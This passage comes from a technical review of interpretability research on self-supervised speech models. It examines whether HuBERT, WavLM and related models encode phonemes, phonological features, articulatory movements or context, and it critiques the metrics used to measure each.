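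This is compatible with the findings of Abdullah and colleagues, who measured how many units a phone uses. Nguyen and colleagues looked at how many phonemes a unit covers. A small example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose k-means sorts 100 frames of /d/ and 100 frames of /g/ into four units:

| Unit | Frames of /d/ | Frames of /g/ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5 |
| 2 | 45 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 45 |
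| 4 | 5 | 45 |

Purity is the accuracy a researcher would get by naming each unit after its most common phoneme. Here it is 180 out of 200, or 90%. Cluster purity is the share of each phoneme's frames that fall in that phoneme's most common unit, and here it is only 45%.

Mutual information is how much knowing the unit reduces uncertainty about the phoneme:

I = H(phoneme) − H(phoneme | unit)

Before we know the unit, /d/ and /g/ are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Once we know it, the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and the uncertainty falls to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits, so units that are 90% pure provide only a little over half of the information needed to identify the phoneme.

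Merging unit 1 with unit 2, and unit 3 with unit 4, leaves purity at 90% and mutual information at 0.53 bits, but doubles cluster purity to 90%. Purity and mutual information therefore cannot distinguish phoneme-sized units from fragments of phonemes. Units 1 and 2 might be /d/ before /i/ and /d/ before /u/.

Splitting a cluster cannot lower purity or mutual information calculated on the same frames. If every frame had its own unit, purity would be 100%. These scores are therefore comparable only between sets with the same number of units.

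Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of HuBERT units. They measured ABX error and trained a classifier to identify the speaker, out of 40 people, from the sequence of units.

| Input | ABX error | Speaker accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 14.0% | 24.4% |
| 50 units | 9.2% | 38.0% |
| 200 units | 7.6% | 61.6% |
| 500 units | 7.7% | 68.4% |
| 2,000 units | 11.0% | 73.2% |
| Representations without clustering | 4.2% | 99.6% |
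| Phoneme labels | 0% | 10.0% |

Engineers use clustering partly because it removes a lot of information about the speaker. But 50 units still reveal the speaker much more often than the phoneme labels do, even though there are nearly as many labels (40, including silence). Among the clusterings, ABX error was lowest with 200 units, five times the number of labels.

ABX error was even lower without clustering, and replacing HuBERT's frames with 50 cluster centres roughly doubled it. If each phoneme formed a tight, well-separated group in HuBERT, this replacement should raise error very little once there were enough clusters. The result fits a continuous map of sounds better than a set of discrete phonemes, although k-means does not always find the best clusters even when good ones exist.

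Nguyen and colleagues mainly wanted to train language models on the units. A model trained on 500 HuBERT units gave real words, such as "brick", a higher probability than made-up ones, such as "blick", 83.1% of the time. A model trained on phoneme labels did so 92.2% of the time. The units clearly carry much of the information needed to learn words, but phoneme labels work better.

### Reading a diagonal

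Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier (2025) repeated this kind of comparison with WavLM in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*. They clustered WavLM's final layer into 125 or 250 units and plotted the match with phonemes as a grid, where each row is a phoneme, each column is a unit, and darker cells mean higher probabilities. They write that the dark diagonal across the grid suggests "the model has captured meaningful phonetic structure".

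K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so a diagonal can appear only if someone sorts the columns. Sorting the units by their best-matching phoneme puts the darkest cell of every column on the diagonal, however weak the match is. Suppose that three phonemes are equally common and three units match them like this:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| /b/ | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| /d/ | 30% | 40% | 30% |
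| /g/ | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The plot has a perfect diagonal if its colours run from white at 30% to black at 40%. But purity is 40%, compared with 33% for guessing, and mutual information is 0.014 bits out of a possible 1.58, or less than 1%. The diagonal would disappear if the columns were in the order 2, 3, 1.

Sorting would not produce a diagonal, though, if the units had no connection with phonemes. The most common phoneme would then be the best match for nearly every unit, and the plot would show a horizontal stripe. The diagonal in Labrak and colleagues' plots is therefore evidence of some match, and the mostly pale cells around it suggest a much stronger match than in the example. They call the plots "quantitative evidence" but don't report purity or mutual information, which would show how strong the match is.

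Clusters of plain acoustic measurements would also produce some diagonal, because an /s/ sounds very different from an /m/. In Nguyen and colleagues' ABX tests on clear recordings, 100 clusters of MFCCs had an error of 20.2% when all the sounds came from one speaker and 33.4% when the speakers differed. With 500 clusters of HuBERT's last layer, the errors were 5.9% and 7.0%. The numbers of clusters differ, but the gap is large, especially across speakers, so HuBERT's units reflect more than acoustic similarity.

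### What clustering leaves out

In Mandarin, pitch can distinguish words, as vowels and consonants do. "Ma" means "mother" with a high level tone and "horse" with a low dipping one. In *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, Osakuade and King (2026) tested whether units preserve this information. They used one HuBERT model trained on Mandarin and another trained on African languages, including Yorùbá, which also has tones. They trained probes to identify the vowel and its tone, before and after clustering.

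Going from the original Mandarin representations to 500 clusters left F1 at 0.99 for vowels but lowered it from 0.94 to 0.70 for tones. In Yorùbá, F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.95 for vowels and from 0.92 to 0.77 for tones. Adding clusters raised the tone scores only slowly, and even 10,000 clusters did not restore them to their original level.

Osakuade and King think that differences between vowels are much larger in the representations than differences between tones. K-means reduces the sum of squared distances, so large differences have a disproportionate effect. If two vowels are 10 units apart and two tones are 1 unit apart, separating the vowels reduces the sum 100 times as much as separating the tones.

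To test this explanation, they first grouped averaged vowels into 50 clusters. They then subtracted each cluster's centre from the representations and grouped what was left into 450 more. The score for tones rose to 0.79 in Mandarin and 0.83 in Yorùbá, with almost no loss for vowels, as expected if vowel differences had been crowding out tone. However, this version needs forced alignment, so it is no longer label-free.

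These results make it harder to interpret the match between units and English phonemes. Mandarin speakers need tone to tell words apart, but k-means loses much of the tone information because the differences between tones are small. K-means may keep English vowels and consonants because the differences between them are large, rather than because they distinguish words.

### Sparse autoencoders

K-means clustering gives each frame a single label. A sparse autoencoder can describe the same frame with dozens of features, so one could respond to the vowel while others respond to the speaker's voice or background noise. Training it doesn't require phoneme labels either, but someone still has to decide what each feature means.

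Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on the last layer of a HuBERT model, using TIMIT recordings. The model's developers had fine-tuned it on transcribed speech, so text had already influenced its representations. Parra chose between training runs partly by how good the features looked, and not only by how well they reconstructed the model's activity.

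To interpret the features, Parra took those whose activity varied most and averaged it over broad classes of sound, such as stops and vowels. Four features responded most to affricates (sounds like "ch"), others responded more to stops than to vowels, and three responded to every class. The class names came from TIMIT, and an average can't show whether a feature for stops responds to all stops or only some. The results are therefore evidence that features are sensitive to kinds of sound, but they provide little evidence about individual phonemes.

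In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) named features after phonemes directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of HuBERT and of the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, with about 50 active per frame. They used forced alignment to assign phoneme labels to the frames of 1,000 recordings, and named a feature after a phoneme if more than half of the feature's active frames had that label.

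This rule can only name features after phonemes. A feature that responds equally to /m/, /n/ and the "ng" of "sing" gets no name, although "nasal" would describe it accurately. The rule labels a feature /s/ if it responds to /s/ 60% of the time and /z/ 40% of the time. It gives the same label to a feature that responds to /s/ only before a particular vowel.

Aparin and colleagues tested the names on another 1,000 recordings. They counted a frame as correct if at least one of its active features had the right name, and got 92% for Whisper's last layer and 89% for HuBERT's. A probe has to commit to one answer, but here a frame can have many. If 50 features were active and each had one of 39 phoneme names at random, the chance of at least one correct name would be

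1 − (38/39)⁵⁰ ≈ 73%

With 10 named features, the rate expected by chance would be 23%. The true chance rate is probably below 73%, because some features have no name and the team counted only those above a threshold. But the 89% is hard to interpret without knowing that rate.

Another method gave features names in plain English. An audio captioning model described the sounds that activated each feature, and a language model summarised the descriptions. The names depended on this method as well as on the features. One feature that responded to the sound "ba" was named "a man is speaking", because the captioning model had learned mostly from music and other non-speech sounds and lacked the vocabulary for anything more precise.

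The features an autoencoder learns also depend partly on chance. When Aparin and colleagues retrained the autoencoder for HuBERT's last layer from a different random start, about 52% of the features had a close counterpart in the other run. For the first layer, only 7% did.

They also tried to erase a single vowel. Using recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet, they ranked the features by how well each identified the letter "A" and removed them one by one. They had to remove 1,152 features, or 19% of the total, before "A" became almost unrecognisable to a classifier. The classifier still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% of the features were gone. The features are therefore partly specific to a vowel, but "A" did not depend on a single feature or even a handful. In text models, removing a few dozen features can be enough to erase a concept such as gender.

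Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues compared seven audio models in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* and found a similar pattern. In CLAP-HTSAT, a model that matches sounds with text, about eight features on average held the evidence for a label. Speech models spread the evidence over more features, and each responded to a wider mix of things.

Aparin and colleagues steered Whisper's features to reduce how often it detects speech where there is none. They found the 100 features that best predicted these errors and pushed each one in the opposite direction. False detections fell from 37% to 11% on average, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Pushing three times as hard raised the word error rate to 98.4%. The experiment shows that some sparse features affect Whisper's behaviour. However, the team did not choose these features for their phoneme names, so the result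 is not evidence that Whisper relies on a feature called /s/ when it transcribes an /s/.

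## Features and articulation as rival descriptions

The representations in which probes find phonemes also fit other descriptions of speech. Linguists describe [b] as a bundle of phonological features, such as being voiced, made with the lips and not nasal. Phoneticians can describe it as a movement in which the lips close and the tongue gets ready for the next vowel. In a bare list of phonemes, /b/ is no closer to /p/ than to /s/, but /b/ and /p/ differ in only one feature, voicing, and their lip movements are nearly the same.

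### Phonological vectors

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether speech models represent features as directions. They borrowed the idea from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives something close to "queen". The sounds [d] and [t] differ in voicing, so subtracting [t] from [d] should leave a vector for voicing, and adding that vector to [p] should give [b]:

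[b] ≈ [d] − [t] + [p]

Suppose a model stores one number for voicing and one for place of articulation, with [b] = (1, 1), [d] = (1, −1), [p] = (−1, 1) and [t] = (−1, −1). Then [d] − [t] + [p] = (1 + 1 − 1, −1 + 1 + 1) = (1, 1), which is [b]. If the model instead gave every sound its own direction, orthogonal to all the others, the result would have a cosine similarity of 0 to [b], as it would to any other sound not used in the sum.

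Choi and colleagues built their analogies from PanPhon, a table that gives each speech sound a value of +, − or 0 (not applicable) for 21 features. Four sounds form an analogy if the first pair differs in exactly the same features as the second. They found 236 such analogies in TIMIT and 468 in VoxAngeles, a collection of recorded words from 95 other languages.

For each set, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the real [b] and the sum, and compared it with two baselines. One was the similarity between two examples of the same phone, and the other was the similarity between [b] and a random different phone. An analogy succeeded if

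different-phone similarity < analogy similarity < same-phone similarity

with no overlap between the 99% confidence intervals. The table shows the success rates, with each model represented by its best layer.

| Representation | TIMIT | VoxAngeles |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

All three speech models were trained only on English, yet 68% of the VoxAngeles analogies included at least one phone outside TIMIT's English set. WavLM's score on VoxAngeles is hard to explain if the model represents speech only as a list of English phonemes.

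The acoustic baseline is stronger than it looks from its 19% success rate, which comes from MFCCs calculated over a whole recording and then cut into phones. When the team cut the audio first and calculated MFCCs for each piece, the success rate rose to 67% on TIMIT and 50% on VoxAngeles. That was higher than wav2vec 2.0 on both datasets and HuBERT on VoxAngeles, but WavLM still had a clear lead. MFCC similarities were also all close to 1, so the margins between success and failure were tiny.

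The success criterion is also rather loose. In the two-number example, [d] has a similarity of 0 to [b], while [b] has a similarity of 1 to itself and an average similarity of (0 + 0 − 1)/3, or −⅓, to the three other sounds. So [d] would pass the test without any arithmetic, because it resembles [b] more than the average sound does.

A second test in the same paper avoids this problem by comparing the differences directly. It measures whether [b] − [p] and [d] − [t] point in more similar directions than the differences from mismatched pairs do. The speech models again scored higher than the acoustic measurements. Only 36 sets from TIMIT and 112 from VoxAngeles qualified, but the result is better evidence that the models represent features as consistent directions.

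### Turning a feature up and down

To study degrees of a feature, Choi and colleagues calculated each phonological vector as a difference of means. For voicing, this is

v = (average of all voiced consonants) − (average of all voiceless consonants)

They then replaced WavLM's representation r with r + λv for the duration of one phone, with λ between −5 and 5. They generated the audio with a vocoder, a network they had trained to turn WavLM's last layer back into sound. They did this for 3,000 utterances per vector and checked whether a suitable acoustic measurement changed with λ. For example, adding the vector for high vowels should lower the first resonance of the vocal tract.

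All eight vectors tested gradually changed the sound in the expected direction. Subtracting the voicing vector from a [b] delayed vocal fold vibration, while adding it made the vibration start earlier, eventually while the lips were still closed. Adding the rounding vector to [i] lowered its resonances, as rounding the lips does, even though English has no rounded version of that vowel. Some effects levelled off. For example, sounds that were already sonorant, such as nasals, could not become much more so.

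These results fit graded features better than binary ones, but some of the gradation comes from the method, because the researchers chose λ from a continuous range. A vocoder that can produce both [p] and [b] may well produce something intermediate from a vector halfway between them, even if no real recording leads WavLM to produce such a vector. A more direct test would check whether the representations of natural sounds with many different voice onset times spread out along the voicing vector or gather at its ends.

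The researchers also chose the features. A difference of means can be computed for any grouping of sounds, such as the phonemes in "pumpkin" against all the others, so finding a voicing vector is not evidence that the model has a voicing feature. The analogies and the changes in sound are evidence of something systematic. But Choi and colleagues tested only PanPhon's features, and they say this makes it hard to tell whether a vector has to match a feature that defines a class of sounds or can match any consistent phonetic difference.

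A vector named for one feature can also include others. English has 24 consonants, of which 9 are voiceless. The other 15 are voiced, and 7 of those are sonorants such as /m/ and /l/. Suppose a model stores voicing and sonorance as two numbers, each 0 or 1. If every consonant counts equally, subtracting the voiceless mean from the voiced mean gives 1 for voicing and 7/15, about 0.47, for sonorance. Adding this "voicing" vector to /p/ would make it voiced and about half sonorant.

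Choi and colleagues' vectors for voicing, sonorance and nasality were positively correlated. When they calculated a vector from a single pair of phones, such as [b] and [p], its similarity to the vector from the full data was only about 0.5. They suggest that a pair often differs in several features at once, so a single subtraction mixes those features.

### Movements of the tongue and lips

Features describe how the mouth produces speech, but only in broad categories. To measure the actual movements, researchers glue small sensors to a speaker's tongue, lips and lower teeth and track them with a magnetic field, a technique called electromagnetic articulography.

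Cho, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of Vocal Tract Articulation in Self-Supervised Learning of Speech*, used such recordings of eight English speakers. For each speaker, they fitted a linear regression to predict the front-to-back and vertical positions of six sensors from single frames of a speech model. The average correlation between predicted and recorded positions was 0.81 for WavLM and 0.80 for the larger HuBERT. With only five minutes of training data per speaker, HuBERT still reached 0.77.

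*Self-Supervised Models of Speech Infer Universal Articulatory Kinematics* (Cho, Mohamed and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to 62 speakers of English, Mandarin and Italian. English-trained models averaged 0.835, compared with 0.66 for acoustic features, and models trained on other languages also averaged more than 0.8. The team had filtered out fluctuations above 6 Hz as noise, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2022.

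Cho and colleagues also found that a linear map plus an offset could convert one speaker's predicted movements into another's. Correlations were around 0.85 or higher within groups that shared a dialect. The map mostly matched tongue tip with tongue tip and lip with lip, as expected if it corrects for anatomy and sensor placement. They conclude that the models infer the movements behind the sound, and suggest that these movements may be the continuous space in which the models represent phonetics.

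Some of the advantage over acoustic features may come from context, because a transformer's frames reflect the surrounding speech and MFCCs mostly don't. The sensors don't record vocal fold vibration or the opening to the nose, and the lips close for [b], [p] and [m] alike. A model could therefore lose the differences between these three consonants and still get a high articulatory score.

The score may also partly measure how good a model is in general. In the 2022 study, its ranking of models had a rank correlation of 0.93 with a leaderboard of ordinary speech tasks. The best layers for predicting movements were similar to those for decoding phonemes. Cho and colleagues call this natural because articulation can characterise phonemes.

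### Why the descriptions are hard to separate

A high score for one description does not rule out the others, because phonemes, features and movements are all related. Researchers often compute features directly from phone labels. *Probing in the Wild* (2026) trained probes for "articulatory features" on Mandarin sub-dialects without measuring speakers' mouth movements. A recogniser labelled the phones, and PanPhon converted each label into 22 feature values. Any representation from which a probe can identify the phone therefore also contains these features.

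Feature probes also tend to look more accurate than phone probes. If a probe gets each of 21 features right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 21 right only about 81% of the time (0.99²¹). The same performance could therefore appear as 99% in one paper and 81% in another.

Movements don't follow from phonemes by definition, but they are surprisingly predictable from them. Singh, Illa and Ghosh (2019), in *A comparative study of estimating articulatory movements from phoneme sequences*, recorded ten Indian speakers reading 460 English sentences. They trained neural networks to predict the sensor positions from different inputs:

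| Input | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Phonemes in order, without timing | 0.81 |
| Phonemes with start and end times | 0.82 |
| MFCCs | 0.85 |
| MFCCs and timed phonemes | 0.88 |

Phoneme labels alone predict movements about as well as WavLM did in the 2022 study. The comparison is loose, since Singh and colleagues used different speakers and nonlinear networks that could take neighbouring phonemes into account. They also stretched the predictions from untimed phonemes to line up with the recordings before scoring them, though the timed version did just as well. A correlation of 0.81 is therefore compatible with a model that represents strings of phonemes. To argue for articulation specifically, researchers would need to show that adding the model's representations to timed phonemes improves the prediction.

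Training a model to transcribe speech can also improve its fit to feature and articulatory descriptions. Choi and colleagues compared XLSR-53, a multilingual model, with two versions that other teams had fine-tuned to recognise phones. The feature analogies succeeded more often in the fine-tuned versions at nearly every layer. Fine-tuning the smaller wav2vec 2.0 on transcribed English raised its articulatory score from 0.76 to 0.78.

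Neuroscientists have run into the same difficulty. Daube, Ince and Gross (2019), in *Simple Acoustic Features Can Explain Phoneme-Based Predictions of Cortical Responses to Speech*, recorded magnetic brain activity from 24 people listening to an hour-long story. They found that simple acoustic features could account for predictions that researchers had credited to phonemes. *Dynamic Time-Locking Mechanism in the Cortical Representation of Spoken Words* describes an analysis of this kind in which phoneme onset times, without the phonemes' identities, improved predictions about as much as articulatory labels did. Studies of speech models could use the same control by comparing a probe with a baseline that includes the timing of the phonemes but not their identities.

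### Fit and number of parameters

If two descriptions fit equally well, the one that needs fewer numbers is preferable. *Simulating articulatory trajectories with phonological feature interpolation* (Ortiz Tandazo, Schatz and colleagues, 2024) made perhaps the most direct comparison, although it did not involve a speech model. The researchers described each phoneme by its label or by its features, placed that description at the phoneme's midpoint, and drew straight lines between midpoints. They then used linear regression to predict the tongue, lip and jaw movements of six speakers from these lines.

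| Description | Numbers per time step | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Phoneme labels | 47 | 0.645 |
| Traditional features | 26 | 0.630 |
| Positions and degrees of constriction, as categories | 32 | 0.608 |
| Positions and degrees of constriction, as single values | 8 | 0.511 |
| Traditional features and phoneme labels | 73 | 0.679 |

The traditional features did almost as well as the labels with 45% fewer numbers. The difference of 0.015 is not much larger than the standard error across speakers, which averaged 0.01. The description closest to actual mouth positions did worst, though it improved considerably when the team replaced its fixed values with categories.

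The last row seems to show that features add something to phonemes, but a little algebra shows where the gain can come from. Let y(t) be the interpolated phoneme labels and M the table that converts labels into features. A regression on the features with weights a then gives

a·(M y(t)) = (Mᵀa)·y(t)

which is also a regression on the labels. Features with a fixed value for every phoneme therefore can't give a linear regression any new information. Adding them still raised the correlation from 0.645 to 0.659, probably because of how the team trained the regression.

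The rest of the gain, from 0.659 to 0.679, came from leaving some features unspecified and filling them in from neighbouring sounds. A [b], for instance, doesn't require any particular tongue position, so the tongue can move straight from the vowel before it to the vowel after it, which a plain list of phonemes can't express.

### Unfamiliar sounds

Features should have an advantage with sounds missing from the training data, because new sounds can be new combinations of familiar features. Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a phone recogniser on this idea in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*. They calculated phonological vectors from TIMIT and measured how strongly WavLM's representation of each frame pointed along each vector. The recogniser chose the phone whose features in PanPhon best matched those measurements. They compared it with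 two versions of WavLM that they had fine-tuned to output TIMIT's phones, one frame by frame and the other as a sequence.

| Recogniser | Error on TIMIT | Error on VoxAngeles |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 22.9 | 24.3 |
| Phones, frame by frame | 8.7 | 40.2 |
| Phones, as a sequence | 7.2 | 22.4 |

The feature recogniser was much worse on English, but its error hardly rose on the other 95 languages, while the frame-by-frame phone recogniser's error more than quadrupled. The sequence recogniser's error also rose sharply, but it was still the lowest both on English and on the other languages. The results therefore support features over frame-by-frame phone classifiers, but not over phones in general.

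When Bharadwaj and colleagues supplied the correct phone boundaries, the feature recogniser's error on VoxAngeles was 6.4 for phones that occur in TIMIT and 9.4 for those that don't. They describe this as recognising unseen phones "nearly as well", though the error is almost 50% higher. Answers also get partial credit under the error measure for sharing features with the correct phone, so a recogniser limited to English phones could get a fairly low error by always choosing the nearest one. The paper doesn't report the error for that strategy on the unseen phones.

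The paper lists 47,000 learnable parameters for the feature recogniser and 316 million for each of the two phone recognisers. Most of that gap arises because the team retrained all of WavLM for the phone recognisers but left it frozen for the feature recogniser. A linear probe for 39 phonemes on WavLM's 1,024 numbers per frame would need about 40,000 parameters, slightly fewer than the feature recogniser has. Features save parameters when there are many more sounds to cover. PanPhon lists over 5,000, and a linear probe with separate weights for each would need more than 5 million parameters.

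### Sounds on which the descriptions disagree

Researchers could learn more from sounds for which the descriptions lead to different predictions. If a model sorts stops into /b/ and /p/, sounds with intermediate voice onset times should mostly fall near one group or the other. If it has a graded voicing feature, these sounds should fall between the groups, ordered by voice onset time. The sensor recordings don't support a clear prediction because they don't include vocal fold vibration.

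Grouping by place or manner of articulation could help show whether a model's categories reflect articulatory movement or sound. In *Self-supervised speech unit discovery from articulatory and acoustic features using VQ-VAE*, Georges, Schwartz and Hueber (2022) trained networks to find discrete units in articulatory or acoustic data. The networks organised sounds mainly by place when given articulatory data, which would put [b] near [m], and mainly by manner when given acoustic data, which would put [b] near [d]. Abdullah and colleagues found something like the acoustic pattern in wav2vec 2.0's codebook, where /g/ was closest to other stops, but the model's transformer layers could be organised differently.

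The American "r" would be a harder test. Some speakers curl the tip of the tongue up and others bunch the tongue's body, but the results sound almost identical. A model that had recovered movements should represent the two differently, and a probe trained on some speakers should identify which tongue shape a new speaker used. If the probe failed, or did no better than one trained on plain acoustics, that would be evidence against the claim that the model infers how speakers move their mouths, even if its representations correlate well with sensor positions elsewhere.

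## How much neighbouring sounds change a representation

A list of phonemes or features describes the /d/ of "di" and the /d/ of "du" identically, but a speech model may represent them differently. Part of the difference is already in the recording, because the vowel affects how the /d/ is pronounced (coarticulation). This part is a sign that the model's representations reflect the sound. The transformer itself can add more context by moving information about the vowel into the frames of the [d], which could make the representations of the two /d/s either more or less alike.

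### The same neighbours or any neighbours

Hallap, Dupoux and Dunbar (2022), in *Evaluating context-invariance in unsupervised speech representations*, measured context dependence by running two versions of an ABX test on English audiobooks. A, B and X all had the same sounds before and after them in one version, and could have any neighbouring sounds in the other. Hallap and colleagues extracted only the sound being tested, whereas earlier tests of this kind had extracted three sounds at a time, comparing "flu" with "fru" for instance, so the comparison included the neighbours.

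The table gives their results on clean recordings for HuBERT and for a spectrogram, which has learned nothing.

| | Same neighbours | Any neighbours | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, one speaker | 1.56% | 7.26% | 4.7 | 5.7 points |
| Spectrogram, one speaker | 12.41% | 21.13% | 1.7 | 8.7 points |
| HuBERT, different speakers | 2.13% | 8.04% | 3.8 | 5.9 points |
| Spectrogram, different speakers | 19.09% | 24.85% | 1.3 | 5.8 points |

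With one speaker, varying the neighbouring sounds raises HuBERT's error by 5.7 points, to 4.7 times its original level. It raises the spectrogram's error by 8.7 points, to 1.7 times its original level. Hallap and colleagues write that the problem disproportionately affects the best models, which is true of the ratios but not of the absolute increases.

Both measures are valid. The difference counts the extra errors made when the neighbours vary, and HuBERT has fewer of these than the spectrogram. The ratio reflects the proportion of errors with varied neighbours that disappear when the neighbours match, which is 79% for HuBERT and 41% for the spectrogram.

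A third calculation gives a third answer. Suppose X is closer to A than to B by an average margin m, and that the margin varies from comparison to comparison along a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The error is then

error = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. HuBERT's two errors correspond to margins of 2.15 and 1.46 standard deviations, and the spectrogram's to 1.15 and 0.80. Both margins shrink by just under a third, so by this measure the two are about equally context-bound. With different speakers, HuBERT's margin shrinks by 31% and the spectrogram's by 22%. These figures therefore can't settle whether HuBERT depends on context more than the acoustics do, and a paper that reports only the ratio or only the difference has in effect picked an answer.

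Two findings don't depend on that choice. HuBERT has a lower error rate with varied neighbours (7.26%) than the spectrogram has with matched ones (12.41%). HuBERT is also affected more by a change of context than by a change of speaker. With matched neighbours, changing the speaker raises the error rate by 6.7 points for the spectrogram but only 0.6 for HuBERT, whereas the increase from changing the context is still two thirds as large for HuBERT as for the spectrogram.

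Later tests gave similar results for other models. In *Improving Spoken Language Modeling with Phoneme Classification*, Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2024) averaged error rates over speaker conditions and over clean and harder recordings. Varying the neighbouring sounds roughly tripled the error, from 3.78% to 11.55% for wav2vec 2.0, from 2.54% to 8.26% for WavLM and from 2.98% to 9.04% for HuBERT.

Poli and colleagues then fine-tuned HuBERT on 100 hours of labelled speech to classify phonemes, and its error with varied neighbours fell to 1.87%. With only ten minutes of labelled speech, it fell to about 2.4%. A model organised by phoneme can therefore do far better on this test than HuBERT does before fine-tuning. The small amount of labelled speech needed suggests that the necessary information was already easy to extract, but the network learned to disregard context from the labels.

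### Misplaced boundaries

The gap might be an artefact of timing. HuBERT's training doesn't force it to keep information about a sound in exactly the frames where the labels place that sound. If the information sat a frame or two early, each cut-out sound would include some information about its neighbour, which would cause errors only when the neighbours vary.

Hallap and colleagues made the test more sensitive to timing. The usual method aligns two recordings in time before comparing them, which can compensate for small shifts. They replaced it with an average weighted towards the middle of each sound. To confirm that this would reveal bad timing, they tried it on plain phoneme labels after moving half the boundaries two frames later. The error rose from 1.84% to 3.70% with matched neighbours and from 2.95% to 4.46% with varied ones.

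HuBERT's errors rose much less, from 1.56% to 1.91% on the matched score and from 7.26% to 7.86% on the unmatched one. Hallap and colleagues put the change at under 14% of the original error, but HuBERT's matched error rose by 22%. That rise is still only 0.35 points, which is tiny beside the original 5.7-point gap between the two scores, so bad timing probably explains very little of the gap.

They also did the reverse, adding context by replacing each frame with the average of the frames around it. With a window of seven frames, HuBERT's error across speakers rose from 2.13% to 3.20% for matched neighbours and from 8.04% to 15.34% for varied ones. A window of three frames slightly lowered the error for matched neighbours, to 2.06%, but raised the error for varied ones to 9.24%. So a model can improve on the standard ABX test while becoming more dependent on context.

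### Inherited and added context

*A Quantitative Measure of the Impact of Coarticulation on Phone Discriminability* (Schatz, Turnbull and colleagues, 2017) measured the part of this effect that speech models inherit from the acoustics. The study ran ABX tests on MFCCs from about six hours each of English and Japanese, changing either the preceding sound or the following one. The average loss of accuracy for English vowels ranged from 5.3 points for the vowel of "beat" to 13.5 for the vowel of "book". Among consonants, most fricatives, such as /s/, lost little accuracy, while most stops, such as /d/, lost a lot. Changing the following sound usually reduced accuracy more than changing the preceding one, as phoneticians would expect, since speakers prepare for the next sound while still producing the current one.

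Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, isolated what the transformer adds. They started from the output of the convolutional layers, where each frame still reflects only 25 milliseconds of sound, and calculated how much a tiny change in one frame would alter the transformer's representation of another:

s(t, τ) = √( Σ (∂h_t,d / ∂x_τ,k)² )

Here x_τ is the transformer's input at frame τ, h_t is a layer's representation of frame t, and the sum runs over all the numbers in both vectors.

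In HuBERT, a frame's own input had by far the most influence on its representation, and the influence of other frames fell quickly with distance in both directions. Other frames' share of the influence grew over the first seven layers of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, then levelled off. This share stayed lower in an untrained transformer, so training adds context. Phone probes also tended to have lower error on layers where the share was higher, except in the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0.

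The range was rather short, a little shorter than in a network that Meng and colleagues had trained to classify phones and much shorter than in one they had trained to classify words. In a second experiment, they cut off the audio around each frame. Phone error at HuBERT's ninth layer was 11.9% with the whole recording and 12.5% when the model received everything up to the frame but only 400 milliseconds after it. That is about five phones, since phones in TIMIT last 83 milliseconds on average, according to Bharadwaj and colleagues.

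Meng and colleagues measured roughly equal influence from before and after the frame, whereas Schatz and colleagues had found that the following sound matters more in the acoustics. The two studies measured different things, but the difference hints that the transformer does more than amplify the coarticulation in its input.

Influence alone doesn't reveal what the context is for. Suppose that a following [u] shifts the sound of a [d] by an amount α in some direction. If the transformer detects the [u] and shifts the representation by −α in the same direction, it undoes the coarticulation, and the two /d/s become more alike. If it instead records the [u] by a shift β in a new direction at right angles to the first, the distance between the two /d/s grows from α to

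√(α² + β²)

Meng and colleagues' method would detect influence in both cases. Human listeners correct for neighbouring sounds to some extent, but *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026) found no sign that wav2vec 2.0 corrects for neighbouring tones unless it is fine-tuned.

HuBERT's 5.7-point penalty can't be divided into inherited and added parts either, because the transformer may have removed some of the inherited part while adding some of its own. A researcher could separate the two by splicing one recording of a [d] before several different vowels and comparing the frames from the middle of the [d]. The sound there would be identical every time, so any difference between those frames would have to come from the transformer.

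### Three phones in one frame

In March 2026, Choi and colleagues described how speech models arrange this context. They took the central frame of each phone in TIMIT and in VoxAngeles, the collection of 95 other languages, and calculated phonological vectors from WavLM's last layer. This time they calculated them for the features of the neighbouring phones as well as the current one. The voicing vector for the previous phone, for example, is

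v₋₁ = (average frame after a voiced consonant) − (average frame after a voiceless consonant)

Choi and colleagues found that WavLM represents features such as voicing with nearly orthogonal vectors for different positions relative to the current phone. This makes it possible to tell the current phone's voicing from its neighbour's. The first sound of "boy" in "this boy" is voiced and follows a voiceless sound, while the first sound of "pen" in "his pen" is voiceless and follows a voiced one. If WavLM used a single voicing direction for every position, adding the two voicing values would give the same total in both cases. The features had the same relations to each other within each position, with high opposed to low, for instance. The vectors were longest for the current phone, shorter for its immediate neighbours and shorter again two phones away.

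They then tracked WavLM's frames across phone boundaries in TIMIT. When a voiced sound followed a voiceless one, similarity to the "next phone is voiced" vector fell and similarity to the "current phone is voiced" vector rose. The two curves crossed at the boundary that TIMIT's annotators had marked.

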